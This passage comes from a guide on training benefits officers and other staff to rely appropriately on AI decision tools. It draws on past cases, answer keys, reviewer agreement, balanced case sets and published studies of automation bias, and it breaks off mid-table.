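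Such patterns often depend on where an organisation uses the tool. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, the dashboard underrated one applicant because it did not recognise "Magister", an Austrian academic title. The researchers planted that mistake, but a real tool developed for another country could easily make it. An Austrian recruiter who has seen it once will probably spot it again, but a course written for recruiters everywhere is unlikely to mention it. DWP's fairness assessment found a real pattern, by age group, in its fraud model's errors.

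A particular tool's wrong flags may not cluster in certain kinds of claim. If they are spread evenly, officers could still learn from old cases how to weigh evidence, but not where to expect the next mistake. An organisation can check this before it pays for any training by sorting a few months of known errors by type of case.

**Staff have information that the tool lacks.** An officer can phone an employer, read a handwritten letter or remember that the local cannery pays its workers in one sum at the end of the season. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), which proposes teaching people about an AI system through examples of its behaviour, calls this "side information". The system's explanations can't take it into account, so users have to learn for themselves what it shows about whether the system is right. A good case history lets them learn this because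 it records both the output and the fact that eventually proved it wrong. Another organisation's cases are less useful if its tool receives different data or its staff have access to different records.

Without extra information, people may have little to add. The physicians who scored lower than the language model on its own worked from written cases, and probably had almost no information about the patients that the model lacked. An officer who sees only the fields the tool uses is in a similar position, except where the tool misapplies a rule that the officer understands.

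**Practice carries over best to similar tasks.** *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training* (Neal, Godley and colleagues, 2006) offers some support for this. In the study, trainees learning to make decisions in emergencies such as fires seemed to combine general rules with comparisons to examples they remembered. People who judge a new case partly by its resemblance to old ones should benefit from having seen similar cases.

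*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, also provides some evidence from AI tools. Some novices learned the task with an AI system's help and others without it. When they later used the system, those who had trained with it departed from its correct recommendations less often. The results for wrong recommendations depended on the cut-off above which the researchers counted the AI as having called a case malignant. With one cut-off the groups didn't differ, but with a stricter one the novices who had trained with the AI rejected more wrong recommendations. The experiment supports practising with the tool one will use, but both groups learned the same medical task, so it doesn't show that the cases have to come from one's own organisation.

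This is the least secure of the three premises. The French pupils improved after practising on unrelated subjects, so some skills, such as checking whether an answer fits the question, seem to carry over. Other skills are harder to transfer. For example, exercises on chatbot answers won't teach an officer how a cannery pays its staff.

### Bias, rare errors and stale cases

The most serious objection to using past cases is that they carry past bias. If officers used to treat seasonal workers as dishonest, their old files will contain many refusals that look correct, and new officers who practise on them will learn the same prejudice. Vicente and Matute showed how easily people absorb a pattern of errors. In their third experiment, participants judged images with an AI's help, then judged more without it. In the second phase, unwarned participants misjudged 24% of the kind of image the AI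 had always got wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used the AI. Warned participants misjudged 15%, which was not significantly different from the 6%.

The remedy is to teach from a checked answer instead of the original decision. Checking takes a lot of time because someone has to reopen the file, and in some cases the right answer can't be established. Generic cases don't avoid the problem entirely, since whoever wrote them had assumptions too, but the writer at least knows the intended answer. An organisation without the resources to check its old decisions would do better with invented cases.

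Another objection is that some errors are too rare to supply enough cases. Suppose the benefits office receives its 1,000 claims every month. It makes 60 wrong flags a month, or 720 a year, which is plenty even if it can confirm only some of them. But it also misses ten serious errors a month, and these stay hidden among 900 unflagged claims. If the office audited a random 5% of those claims, it would read 45 files a month and find one missed error every two months, or about six a year.

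Six cases are too few to represent everything the tool misses, and officers might focus on them too narrowly. In one of Neal and colleagues' experiments, trainees received general instruction about the kinds of conditions in which a decision rule does not apply. They fixated on the conditions mentioned and became worse at noticing others in which the rule might also fail. Officers who have practised on six missed claims, four of them about undeclared rent, may likewise look for rent and overlook a forged payslip. Organisations that use the same tool could pool their missed cases, and trainers could add invented ones. Both steps lose some of the local detail that justified using an organisation's own cases, but that loss is reasonable when the errors are rare.

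Past cases can also become outdated when the supplier retrains the tool, the owner moves the threshold, or parliament changes the benefit rules. If a new version of the tool handles seasonal pay correctly, officers who learned to doubt those flags will start clearing claims that the tool has rightly flagged. Training on past cases can therefore do harm after an update, whereas a general lesson on why AI systems fail would merely be unhelpful. A lesson based on the age differences in DWP's model, for example, might no longer hold after the planned retraining. The organisation therefore has to keep paying someone to check its cases against each new version and withdraw the ones that no longer apply.

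### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared staff trained on their own organisation's cases with staff trained on generic cases to see which group uses an AI tool better. The argument for using an organisation's own cases therefore rests on reasoning and on studies of related questions.

One of the closest studies comes from firefighting. Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, worked with 59 experienced firefighters who were training to command at incidents. They studied stories based on real events. One group read versions in which the commander made mistakes with severe consequences, while the other read about the same incidents handled without error. The results gave some support to the idea that people learn more from others' mistakes than from others' successes.

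The firefighters' results are a reason to include cases in which a colleague followed a decision tool's wrong output and somebody suffered for it. They offer little evidence on whether the cases must come from the trainees' own workplace, because both groups read about the same realistic incidents. An organisation's own cases might hold trainees' attention better than a stranger's, but they might also embarrass the people involved, and the results don't show which effect is stronger.

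An organisation has to choose its training without that comparison. Its own cases are probably the better choice where errors follow a pattern, the organisation can establish what happened, and the tool changes slowly enough for the lessons to last. Many benefits offices could meet these conditions for wrong flags, since a payslip or an appeal often shows whether a flag was correct. An employer that screens job applicants will find it harder, because it rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

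## Choosing and preparing past cases

An organisation that trains staff on its own cases first needs to find cases where it knows whether the tool was right. Files seldom contain that information on the day of the decision. It comes later, through appeals, audits and similar events, each of which reveals some kinds of error more often than others.

### Where to find cases

The decision log should contain every output and every human decision. The benefits office can use it to count how often officers disagreed with the tool, but somebody has to look at those claims again to find out how often the officers were right.

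| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Every output and every decision | Whether either was right |
| Overrides | Claims on which an officer disagreed with the tool, often with reasons | Wrong outputs that officers accepted |
| Appeals | Decisions that a claimant had a reason to contest | Claimants who gave up, and nearly all overpayments |
| Complaints | Confusing letters, delays and unfair treatment | People who never learned that a tool was involved |
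| Random audits | Errors that nobody had noticed | Rare errors, unless the office reads a great many files |

Suppose again that officers clear only 30 of the month's 60 wrongly flagged claims. The office can find those 30 among the overrides. The other 30 claimants lose money, and if ten of them appeal and win, the office learns of ten more wrong flags. The remaining 20 stay in the log and look like correct flags. They may also differ from the ones the office knows about, since a claimant with an adviser is probably more likely to appeal. To find them, the office has to audit some refusals that nobody contested.

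Missed claims are harder to find, since a random audit would turn up only about six a year. The office could probably find more by auditing claims that scored just below the threshold. Those cases would be fine for practice, but the office still needs the random audit to estimate how often the tool misses errors overall, because it picked the below-threshold cases for being doubtful.

### Settling the answer key

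The answer key is the agreed judgement on each training case, with the reasons for it. The eventual outcome is a better basis for the key than the original decision, but it can also mislead. Suppose an officer paid a claim the tool hadn't flagged, and a tip-off later revealed that the claimant had a second job not mentioned in the file. The tool missed an error, but the officer did nothing wrong. If this were marked as the officer's mistake in the key, trainees would learn to suspect claims even when they had no evidence of a problem.

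The key therefore needs two answers for each case: what was true, and what a careful officer could have concluded from the file at the time. Reviewers who already know the outcome find the second question hard. Once they have heard about the second job, a vague line on a bank statement looks like an obvious clue. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the office can limit it by revealing the case in stages:

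1. A clerk removes the tool's output, the officer's decision and everything that reached the file afterwards.
2. Two reviewers separately decide the claim, cite their evidence and note how sure they are.
3. Both reviewers see the output and record whether the file supports it.
4. Both learn the outcome and record whether it changes their answer, without deleting the earlier one.
5. They discuss any disagreement, and a third person settles it or marks the case as unresolved.

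Hiding the output at the start matters because reviewers are as open to automation bias as anyone else.

Preparing files like this takes a lot of work. In Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 British mammogram readers worked in pairs to settle old cases, including ones on which a human reader and an AI system had disagreed. The original paperwork would have revealed the final decision, so research radiographers copied out the earlier readers' notes and diagrams by hand. To establish who really had cancer, the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, and for women under 68 they treated a mammogram as normal only if a later one was normal too.

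Even with such good follow-up, the outcome alone would have made a crude answer key. The readers overruled the AI system on 93 women who did have cancer, and judged by outcome, all 93 decisions were mistakes. Experts could locate the cancer on the images for 84 of these women, but in 36 of those cases the system had marked only the wrong places. A reader who looked there and found nothing had a good reason to overrule the system. The key for such a case should record that the system's output was right but the places it marked were wrong.

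### Checking that reviewers agree

Before anyone teaches from the answer key, the office should check that its reviewers agree on what counts as a wrong output. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 outputs. Each calls 30 wrong, and their judgements match on 84 outputs.

| | Reviewer B: wrong | Reviewer B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Reviewer A: right | 8 | 62 | 70 |
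| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Agreement of 84% sounds high, but two people who each picked 30 outputs at random would often agree as well. They would both say "wrong" on 9% of outputs (0.3 × 0.3) and both say "right" on 49% (0.7 × 0.7), which makes 58% in total. A statistic called Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond that level and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.62

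A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but the office still has 16 disputed outputs to settle. Some of these disputes may show that a benefit rule is unclear, and the office should clarify any such rule before training anyone to apply it.

Percentage agreement is most misleading when errors are rare. If each reviewer called 7 of the 100 outputs wrong and they agreed on 90, kappa would be just 0.23, because there would be only two outputs that both called wrong.

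Two reviewers can reach a high kappa and still give wrong answers, for example because both distrust seasonal workers. Choosing one reviewer from outside the team, such as an appeals officer, makes a shared prejudice less likely.

### Building a balanced set

The office now has a bank of checked cases and has to choose which ones to teach. Choosing at random works badly. If the office drew 20 of its 1,000 claims this way, about 18 would be unflagged, and on average only 1.4 would contain a tool error. The tool misses 1 claim in 100, so about 82% of training groups (0.99^20) would see no missed claims.

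The usual remedy is a stratified set, for which the office sorts its cases by type and takes a fixed number from each. A set of 20 might look like this:

| Tool's output | Officer followed the tool | Officer departed from the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flag | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong flag | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rightly not flagged | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Missed error | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The set needs cases where the officer and the tool disagreed, because cases without conflict teach little about reliance. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, an experiment on diagnosing diseases with AI advice, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out that if a person's first judgement already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. The set also needs some cases where overriding the tool was a mistake. If the officer who disagrees with the tool is always right, trainees will soon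 work out that disagreeing is the right answer.

Five missed errors would use up most of a year's random audits, so the office may need some invented ones, which it should label.

Within each type, the most useful cases come in pairs that look alike but have different answers. For example, a cannery worker who was wrongly flagged after receiving the season's pay in one sum should be paired with another seasonal worker who was rightly flagged and had hidden a second job. Without the second case, trainees may learn to clear every seasonal worker. The office should also set some cases aside for testing before anyone teaches from the case bank, since trainees can't take a fair test on cases they have already discussed.

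### Telling trainees the true error rate

The tool is wrong in 11 of those 20 cases (55%), compared with 7% of claims in ordinary work. Trainees who assume the set is typical may learn to override the tool too often.

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI system's advice. Some participants first practised on eight reviews. The advice was wrong on half of them, and participants got feedback after each one. The researchers didn't tell anyone how accurate the system was. They had hoped that practice would make people rely on the system more appropriately, but it only made them rely on it less. They think one likely reason is that people who saw the system's weaknesses early went on to underrate it.

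Trainees should therefore hear the true error rates for flagged and unflagged claims separately, rather than one overall rate. An officer who hears that the tool is wrong 7% of the time may conclude that a flag is 93% reliable, when six in ten flags are wrong. The training set represents flags quite well, since 6 of its 11 are wrong, but it greatly overstates how often unflagged claims contain a serious error. Five of its nine do, compared with one in 90 in ordinary work.

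Telling staff the real proportions may not cancel the effect of the mix of cases they practise on. For *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for pay or prizes. The task was to spot cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the images that needed labels. People also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and got feedback on those. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of the work, and a larger share of their mistakes were false alarms.

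Some of that shift would be welcome for unflagged claims. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when they know how rare it is. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students still missed about half of the cancerous images. Extra practice on missed claims might counteract this tendency, but telling staff an accurate but very low rate, such as one in 90, might reinforce it.

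Participants in these two blood-cell experiments did not check an AI system's output, and He and colleagues did not test a group that knew the system's accuracy. Telling trainees the true rates is therefore a sensible precaution, but it has not been proven to work. It takes a sentence or two, and the office can watch whether officers begin stopping too many good claims.

### Choosing examples with an algorithm

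An organisation with thousands of checked cases could use a computer to choose the most instructive ones. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* describes a method for this.

The method starts by labelling every past case with the better decision-maker. It compares the expected loss, meaning the average cost of mistakes, when the person decides alone with the expected loss when the tool decides:

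r = 1 if the person's expected loss ≥ the tool's expected loss; otherwise r = 0

A label of 1 means "follow the tool", and 0 means "decide for yourself". The right label depends on the person as well as the tool. If officers are no better than the tool at judging whether two people live as a couple, they gain nothing from learning to override it on that question, however often it is wrong.

Next, the method predicts what a trainee would learn from any set of examples. It assumes that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones, which computer scientists call a nearest-neighbour model. If the new case is similar enough to one or more examples, the learner applies their labels, giving the most weight to the most similar examples. If no example is similar enough, the learner relies on old habits. Each example has its own similarity cut-off, written γ.

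Finally, the method builds the set one example at a time. It tries each remaining case z with each possible cut-off γ and keeps the pair that would leave the modelled learner with the lowest total loss L, given the examples D that it has already chosen:

(z, γ) = arg min L(D ∪ {(z, γ)})

It then repeats the step until the set is large enough. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it takes the biggest immediate gain each time and never revises earlier choices. At least a share α of the past cases within an example's cut-off must also have the same label as the example, so that the lesson holds for most of the cases to which a learner would apply it.

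In the benefits office, the method might first choose the case of a wrongly flagged seasonal worker. If officers judge such claims well on their own, "decide for yourself" is the right label for 24 of the 30 flagged seasonal workers, or 80%, which satisfies an α of 0.8. With an α of 0.9, the method would have to narrow the group, perhaps to workers with a single employer. Once this example is in the set, adding a similar one would barely reduce the loss, so the method next chooses a different kind of claim.

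The researchers prove that when α is 1, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of the same size would bring. The proof assumes that learners behave as the model predicts.

The method also needs data on how well people do without the tool. In one simulation, a learner with 30 examples fell 6.4 percentage points short of the best possible choices. The gap grew to 13.5 points when the method had no information about where the learner made mistakes. Many offices lack this information because their officers see the tool's flag on every claim. To get it, an office would have to ask officers to judge a sample of old claims with the tool's output hidden.

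Careful selection may matter less than having examples at all. In another simulation, which involved sorting images, the learner was right 91.0% of the time with no examples, 95.3% with eight random examples and 96.4% with eight chosen by the algorithm.

### How real learners did

The researchers then tried the method on real people, with a simulated AI system that answered questions about short texts. The system was either always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics, so its weak spots should have been easy to learn. Fifty people studied nine examples and wrote down a lesson from each. Only 25 drew the right lessons. They scored 62.8 out of 100 on new questions, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. However, the people who drew the right lessons may have been more capable to begin with.

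The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, about the same as an untaught group (57.6). The taught group was at a disadvantage, because the untaught group could see the system's answer before deciding whether to use it and the taught group couldn't. Still, if half the learners miss a pattern as clean as this one, an organisation shouldn't expect its staff to infer a messier pattern from cases alone.

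Two of the three researchers returned to the problem with new colleagues and gave learners the lesson in writing. In Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, an algorithm looked for groups of cases in which people's habits of using or ignoring the AI system hurt their performance most, and a language model described each group. Learners worked through an example from each group, got feedback and read the description.

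On one task, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, people who had this training were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for people who used the AI system without it. Both groups had read a card that gave the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image, so the training helped beyond what those figures provided. It also made people use the system's answer more often (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%), which suggests that it did more than make them suspicious of the system. On the other task, multiple-choice exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5, the training had no effect.

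Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the training had failed on the exam questions. They used two measures to decide whether a group of cases is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio is the group's wrong outputs divided by its right ones. At the benefits office, seasonal workers account for 24 of the 60 wrong flags, so their coverage is 40%. Their error ratio is 4, from 24 wrong outputs and 6 right ones.

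Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one error in three. In the benefits office, flags as a whole have a ratio of 1.5, so nearly any group would pass that cut-off. The office should instead look for groups with an error ratio well above its own average.

By these measures GPT-3.5 did have weak spots worth teaching, but the 2023 algorithm described them only moderately well. The researchers got better descriptions with a simpler approach, giving the language model GPT-4o a list of the wrong answers and asking what they had in common. An organisation could try this with a current model, if its privacy rules allow it, and then check the suggested patterns against its own counts.

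The researchers also taught 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, using the original 2023 descriptions. This time they measured whether people could predict when the AI system would fail, and 18 of the 20 improved. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because there was no untaught group and everyone answered the same 20 questions before and after. People got worse on four subjects. For questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied a description to questions it didn't fit. Look-alike pairs with different answers should help to prevent this mistake.

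Together, these experiments support teaching recognisable groups of errors more strongly than they support any particular algorithm for finding them. An office with a few hundred checked cases can sort them by type in a spreadsheet, calculate the two measures and pick its examples by hand.

### Two case sets from medical imaging

Radiology departments have used both a vendor's cases and their own to teach people about AI tools. Before the breast-screening study by Warren and colleagues, the AI system's vendor trained the readers with a ten-minute video and 100 cases. Each case showed the system's decision, whether the woman had cancer and, if so, where. All 100 cases came from a screening centre outside the study.

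This approach has practical advantages. The vendor had already established the answers, no reader could recognise a patient or a colleague's mistake, and the training could start before the hospitals had used the system. The early start matters to any organisation with a new tool, because it has no past cases of its own in which the tool was used.

After the training, readers still overruled the system when it was right about 93 women with cancer. They also rightly overruled it in 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. The study had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much the 100 training cases affected either figure. By the end, 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey thought the system marked too many calcifications (small deposits of calcium). Another common complaint was that it was unreliable for women with earlier mammograms, which it doesn't analyse. Both would be good themes for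 a local case set if an audit confirmed them.

Cases from another centre can also hide local problems. Only 0.9% of the images used to develop the system came from Siemens machines, and the AI-assisted process seemed to find slightly fewer cancers on Siemens images than human readers did. The comparison included only 35 cancers, so the difference may be due to chance. But one of the two hospitals had some Siemens machines and the other had none, so a single set of vendor cases could suit one hospital better than the other.

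By contrast, Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025), in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, taught from a Welsh health board's own discrepancies. They ran commercial AI software on chest X-rays taken up to six years before patients' lung cancer diagnoses, and on X-rays of people without the disease, and compared its findings with the original reports. An independent radiologist reviewed the false alarms and traced them to a few recurring causes, such as nipple shadows, shoulder blades, blood vessels seen end-on and an underexposed image.

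A radiologist can use a list like that the next morning, but the choice of cases is lopsided. Twelve of the 15 figures show a possible cancer that the software marked and an original report had missed, and three show false alarms. None shows a cancer that a radiologist caught and the software missed. Someone who learned only from these pictures could conclude that the software may raise false alarms but seldom overlooks anything, a dangerous belief for someone whose job includes catching what it overlooks. The cases were chosen for their interest and not presented as a balanced course, but an organisation that picks its most striking cases will easily end up with a similar set.

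Many organisations will do best to start with a vendor's cases and replace them as they collect their own. They should ask the vendor where the cases came from, which version of the tool produced the outputs, and how many include something the tool missed.

### Recognisable people

Removing names from a file doesn't make the people in it anonymous. The captions in the chest X-ray review omit names but give each lung cancer patient's age and sex, and often their symptoms, smoking history and the time between scans. In a small community, a neighbour might recognise someone from fewer details. Under the GDPR, a file still counts as personal data if someone could reasonably identify the person, so an office in the EU needs a legal basis for using it to train staff.

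To disguise a claimant, the office can change details that don't affect the answer, such as the town, the dates or the number of children, but it has to keep the ones that do. If the answer depends on a worker receiving the whole season's pay in one sum, for example, the office can't turn the worker into a teacher. If the remaining details could still identify the claimant, perhaps because the town has only one cannery and the claimant was its only employee to appeal that year, the office should choose another case or invent one, however instructive the original was.

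A practical test is to show the edited file to someone who worked in the office at the time and ask whether they can tell who it is about. Trainees should use a system that doesn't let them download files, and the full records should stay with the few people who maintain the case bank. Before the office uses a language model to look for patterns in its errors, it has to decide whether claimants' data may leave its own systems.

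### Protecting staff whose mistakes appear

Case histories also expose the officers who decided the claims. In the chest X-ray review, many captions record that the original report found no abnormality and how long it took before a scan revealed an advanced cancer. The reports came from consultant radiologists at one large hospital, so some former colleagues could probably guess who wrote them. The firefighters' stories of serious errors suggest that the most instructive cases may also be the hardest on the people involved.

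Officers who expect their mistakes to be used in training have good reason to avoid recording them. They may stop writing down why they overrode the tool, or stop overriding it, because following a wrong flag looks more excusable than making a mistake alone. The office would then lose its best source of cases and make worse decisions.

The organisation can reduce this risk by removing officers' names, initials and writing habits from the files, and by preferring mistakes that several people have made. Before using a case, it should tell the officer involved and ask what is missing from the file, such as a broken phone line or 60 claims in the queue that day. These details belong in the case history because they help explain why a competent person followed a wrong output.

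The office should also promise in writing that nobody will use the case bank for discipline or performance reviews. The promise should state its exceptions, because the office has to act if reviewers find, for example, that an officer took a bribe. For ordinary mistakes, the office has to keep the promise even when a manager is angry, because staff will judge it by the first case that tests it. Managers can make the promise more believable by contributing their own mistakes, such as a threshold they set too low or a warning from officers that they ignored.

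## Running a session

Once the benefits office has a set of checked cases, it can run the session described here, in which a trainer and about six officers cover four claims in 75 minutes. Nobody has tested this exact timetable, but researchers have tested several of its parts, mostly on students and other novices.

### Four claims in 75 minutes

The trainer spends the first ten minutes explaining what the tool predicts, what data it receives, and how often it is wrong about flagged and unflagged claims. The prediction needs explaining even when it seems obvious. *Sibyl* (2021) describes child-welfare teams using a risk score in a simulated case review. The score, from 1 to 20, reflected how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. One participant said the team didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Benefits officers should likewise be told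 that a flag means a claim resembles earlier ones with serious errors. Some of those errors were honest mistakes, so a flag is not an accusation of fraud.

Each claim then takes 15 minutes.

| Minutes | What officers do | What they practise |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Read the file without the tool's output | Finding evidence, including evidence the tool never receives |
| 5–6 | Write down a decision, how sure they are, and the document that settled it | Forming a view before the tool can influence it |
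| 6–7 | See the output | Asking what the tool could know that they don't |
| 7–8 | Decide again: pay, refuse, ask for more evidence or escalate | Weighing the output, and recognising when to pass a claim on |
| 8–10 | Write down their reasons as they would for the official record | Documenting an override |
| 10–13 | Learn the answer and why the tool was right or wrong, then discuss it | Recognising the tool's limits |
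| 13–15 | Write one rule for next time | Applying the lesson to other claims |

In the last five minutes, officers decide a shortened claim that resembles the one most of them got wrong. According to MIT News, the computer-based training that Mozannar and colleagues developed ends similarly, by repeating the exercises the learner answered incorrectly. In a group session, a similar claim is better than an exact repeat because everyone has just heard the answer to the original.

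At this pace, the set of 20 cases would take five sessions, or a little over six hours per officer. The teams in the *Sibyl* review spent five to ten minutes discussing each case before they decided, so 15 minutes for the whole sequence is tight. The trainer should shorten long files beforehand but leave in some irrelevant pages, because finding the relevant page is part of an officer's job.

### Why officers decide twice

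Comparing the two decisions shows the trainer what each officer needs to learn. An officer who was right and then changed to agree with a wrong output was misled by the tool. An officer who misjudged a wrongly flagged claim before seeing the flag probably has a gap in their knowledge of the benefit rules, which a lesson on automation bias won't fix.

Before revealing the output, the trainer can ask officers to guess whether the tool flagged the claim. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) sketches a similar exercise for child-welfare workers, who would guess a tool's risk score and immediately learn how close they were. A wrong guess shows that an officer misunderstands how the tool behaves, but an officer can predict a flag correctly and still not know whether to believe it.

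When officers decide again, they must be able to choose "ask for more evidence" or "escalate", or they will learn to force every claim into "pay" or "refuse". An officer should escalate a claim to the supervisor if the rules are unclear or if the officer cannot obtain the missing evidence. If the tool keeps making the same mistake, the system owner also needs to know, even if the officer can settle each claim alone.

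Writing down their reasons makes officers check that they have some. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) offers some indirect support for this step. In an online study of house-price prediction, a method meant to encourage critical thinking reduced people's over-reliance on AI more than established ways of explaining the AI's output did. Writing a note about a benefits claim is a different task, so the effect may not carry over.

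The trainer also has to be careful when explaining why the tool failed. Someone can check an explanation like "The tool doesn't receive bank statements", but "The tool is suspicious of cannery workers" is a guess about a model the trainer probably can't inspect, and officers may repeat it for years. If nobody knows why the tool failed, the trainer should say so.

One drawback of this order is that it differs from ordinary work, where the flag is already on the screen when an officer opens the claim. Once officers know the routine, they should do the fourth claim of each session with the output visible from the start.

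### A wrongly flagged claim

A cannery worker declares earnings of £900 a month from April to September. The cannery pays the whole season's wages, £5,400, at the end of September. The tool compares September's pay with the declared £900, finds an excess of £4,500 and flags the claim. But the office's rules spread such a payment over the months the worker earned it in, so the claim is correct.

In the first five minutes, officers see the claim form, a contract and a payslip. The payslip covers 1 April to 30 September, and six months at £900 is £5,400. Officers who notice this write "no error, fairly sure, payslip". Those who look only at the amounts may conclude that the worker hid £4,500.

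Then the trainer reveals the flag. An officer who was fairly sure may now wonder whether the tool has found something else, which is a sensible question to ask. The officer can answer it by checking what the tool receives: monthly pay totals from employers, without the dates that each payment covers. The only total for September is the £5,400 from the cannery, which the payslip has already explained. The officer decides again to pay, and writes:

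"The tool flagged the September income. The payslip (page 4) shows £5,400 for 1 April to 30 September, which equals the £900 a month declared. The contract (page 2) confirms payment at the end of the season. The claim was paid."

A supervisor could check that note in a minute. If the note said only "Tool wrong, claimant genuine", the supervisor would have to read the whole file or take the officer's word for it.

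After hearing the answer, some officers will write a rule such as "ignore flags on seasonal workers", which would let serious errors through. A better rule is "if there is one large payment, find out what period it covers, then keep reading". To test it, the trainer can present the claim of a second cannery worker, who has an identical payslip but also receives £310 a fortnight from a bar not mentioned on the claim form. An officer who stops reading after explaining the cannery payment will wrongly clear that claim.

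### A missed claim

Another claimant lists a part-time job and no other income, and the tool doesn't flag the claim. The bank statements in the file show £450 arriving from the same person on the first of every month, which is rent for a flat the claimant is letting out.

Some officers will notice the payments on their first reading and write "possible undeclared income, not sure". They may be tempted to drop the suspicion when they learn that the tool didn't flag the claim. They should again ask what data the tool receives. It gets pay records from employers but no bank statements, so it couldn't have detected the rent, and officers shouldn't drop the suspicion just because the tool didn't flag the claim.

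Staff who are new to a tool may find this hardest. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians worked with an AI system that withheld some of its predictions. Those who had never used a decision-support tool in their clinical work had a false negative rate (the share of real problems they missed) 13 percentage points higher than when they worked alone. For clinicians who had used one before, the rate rose by 2 points. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to include missed claims in the first session rather than save them for an advanced course.

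On the second decision, the best answer is to ask the claimant about the payments before deciding. They could be a flatmate's share of the bills, so an officer who refuses the claim at once has noticed the right evidence but concluded too much from it. The note might read:

"This was not flagged. Bank statements (pages 6–8) show £450 a month from one payer, which is not on the claim form. I wrote to the claimant on 3 March. The decision is on hold until they reply."

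The answer key separates what was true from what a careful officer could have known. The claimant had undeclared rent, but an officer could only have known that the payments needed explaining. Officers who asked about them should therefore be told that they got the claim right.

The rule for next time should be broader than "look for rent", because trainees in Neal and colleagues' experiment fixated on the conditions that their instruction mentioned. "Look for regular payments that the form doesn't explain" would also catch a second job paid in cash and banked every Friday. If the check takes a minute, applying it to 900 unflagged claims a month takes 15 hours. If it takes ten minutes, the total is 150 hours, which may be too much time to spend finding the ten missed errors. Before the trainer teaches the rule, the supervisor should decide how much time officers can spend on the check.

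### Practising both kinds of failure

Two experiments in Berlin suggest that practice on wrong flags does not make officers more alert to missed claims, so an office with little time may not be able to rely on it to cover both.

In the later study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) asked engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the system's readings themselves, but each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds, and they had two other small tasks at the same time.

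The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, after being warned that it could fail and that they should check it. The aid handled all ten practice faults correctly for one group, but raised no alarm for two of the ten for the other. The experimenter told this second group how well they had detected faults. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

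| Error in the test | Met missed alarms in practice | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

The gap between the groups was large at the first miss but almost gone by the second, presumably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first. Practice with missed alarms didn't protect the students against the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of all the students, 74% carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who did had looked up every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, but followed it anyway.

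In the earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper did the reverse and exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses during practice. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that the aid might fail, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid was silent. Together, the two results suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

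The later experiment counted only 23 students' results, so 18% of a group is about two people, and a single wrong diagnosis at the end of the test could not have revealed a modest difference between the groups. The participants were also students new to the simulation. The results are still a good reason to have every officer work through both a wrong flag and a missed claim, since doing so takes little effort.

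Staff may not be able to learn from the first real miss, even though the gap disappeared in the simulator. There, an undetected fault soon pushed the system outside its safe range, so students had a good chance of noticing that the aid had failed. A benefits officer who pays a missed claim usually sees nothing unusual, then or later, so practice may be the only time the officer finds out about a miss.

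### Practising with the tool before using it

A new officer could learn the benefit rules first and start using the tool on the job, or practise with it from the beginning. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025; later version titled *Tool and Trainer?*) compared similar options in cancer diagnosis. In the first experiment, 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop on ten real lung scans. Half of them saw an AI system's output for those scans. All the trainees then diagnosed 30 more scans, some with the AI and some without.

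| AI in the workshop | AI during the 30 scans | Correct diagnoses | Cancers caught |
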